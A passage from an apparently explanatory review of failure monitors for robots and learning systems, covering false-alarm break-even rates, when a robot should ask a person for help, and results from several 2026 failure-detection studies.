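break-even rate = p / (1 − p) × (average saving per failure) / (cost of a false alarm),

where p is the share of episodes that fail. In one test p was 13.7 per cent. Their monitor, which raised an alarm when the robot's hand stopped making progress, caught 88 per cent of failures and saved 87 steps on each. They priced a reset at ten typical successful runs, so the average saving was 0.079 resets per failure. A false alarm cost 1.24 resets, including the repeated attempt. The break-even rate was therefore 1.0 per cent, while the monitor's actual rate was 7.25 per cent, and the robot would have done better without it.

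Even for a detector that identified every failure immediately, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate was only 2.0 to 3.3 per cent in the two main settings. None of the monitors tested there clearly beat never intervening. None used a forward model, but the same calculation applies to any detector.

These limits are strict because every failure was a timeout, so stopping early saved only time. If each failure also caused damage worth one reset, and every alarm came early enough to prevent it, the break-even rate would rise to about 11 per cent by the same formula, and the monitor would be worth using.

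When a person can help, the robot has to weigh its own diagnosis against the price of a question. In Pathak and Krishna's example, a correct repair costs 1 unit and a wrong one 11, including the second attempt. A question costs 3, and the person's answer is right 80 per cent of the time, unhelpful 15 per cent and wrong 5 per cent. If p is now the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected costs are

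acting alone: 11 − 10p
asking first: 6 − 1.5p.

The robot should ask when p is below 0.59. At p = 0.4, the total loss is 5.4 if it asks and 7.0 if it acts alone. If the question itself adds a loss of only 1, the threshold rises to 0.82, and if it adds 10, the robot should never ask.

A person usually can't respond to an alarm before the danger arrives. At 20 steps per second, the 19 steps of warning needed for the heavy box last about one second. An automatic fallback therefore has to make the robot safe first, and the person can then decide whether it should resume.

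### Scores that track performance

Recent work tries to make the score reflect harm. The simplest way is to monitor performance directly, but this can be slow even where a reward signal exists. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a detector that monitored only the agents' raw return detected a change in just one of three runs, 4,178 episodes after it happened.

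Monitoring a model's error works well when that error is itself the measure of performance. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) compared monitors for a model that estimates radio channels, all calibrated to a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. Two detectors of unfamiliar data flagged 59 and 43 per cent of windows in conditions that did not harm the model's performance. A monitor of the estimation error raised alarms in 82 per cent of harmful windows and 9 per cent of harmless ones. In reinforcement learning, the forward model's error is a less reliable guide because it does not measure how much reward the policy loses. For instance, Domberg and Schildbach's model car lost reward when its wheels were slippery, but its average observation error changed little.

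In *CheckVLA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to estimate the risk of failure from prediction errors. Their simulated household robot plans 50 actions at a time and carries them all out before looking again. Meanwhile, a frozen world model predicts features of the coming images from the planned actions. The risk network receives the recent errors and learns from successful episodes, failures and artificial disturbances such as pushes. Disturbances that the robot overcame count as negative examples, so the network learns to ignore them.

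The system caught 77.9 per cent of failures early enough for a new plan to help, with false alarms in 4.8 per cent of successful episodes. It caught 66.1 per cent without combining errors over time, and 48.6 per cent with a world model that did not receive the actions. Giving the world model the actions made far more difference here than in Mittag and colleagues' comparison.

In undisturbed episodes, the robot failed 47 per cent of the time when the risk score was high and 13 per cent when it was low, so even this score's high-risk warnings were wrong about half the time. A single replanned sequence prevented failure in 16.9 per cent of the disturbed episodes that would have failed and caused failure in 2.8 per cent of those that would have succeeded. The disturbances were brief, so the results may not carry over to a lasting change in friction or mass.

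Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *EgoOddball*. They trained five probabilistic networks to predict a simulated arm's movements and measured surprise by dividing the prediction errors by the total predicted spread. Adding this measure to a classifier that already used the task, the elapsed time and the arm's motion raised its AUROC for predicting failure by 0.0099, less than the 0.02 they had set in advance as a useful gain. The physics never changed, so the test shows that surprise helps little in predicting ordinary failures, but it doesn't show how well surprise predicts failures caused by a shift.

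Li and colleagues also found that elapsed time alone can look like early warning. If successful episodes end at success and failed ones run to a time limit, a clock that raises an alarm after a fixed number of steps separates them well. On one task, such a clock reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of failures and successes classified correctly) of 97.1 per cent, against 71.2 per cent for a published failure detector. In another test, changing only the rule for ending episodes raised the clock's accuracy from 50 to 96.5 per cent. To remove this advantage, they compare only episodes still running at the same step, which the clock classifies identically.
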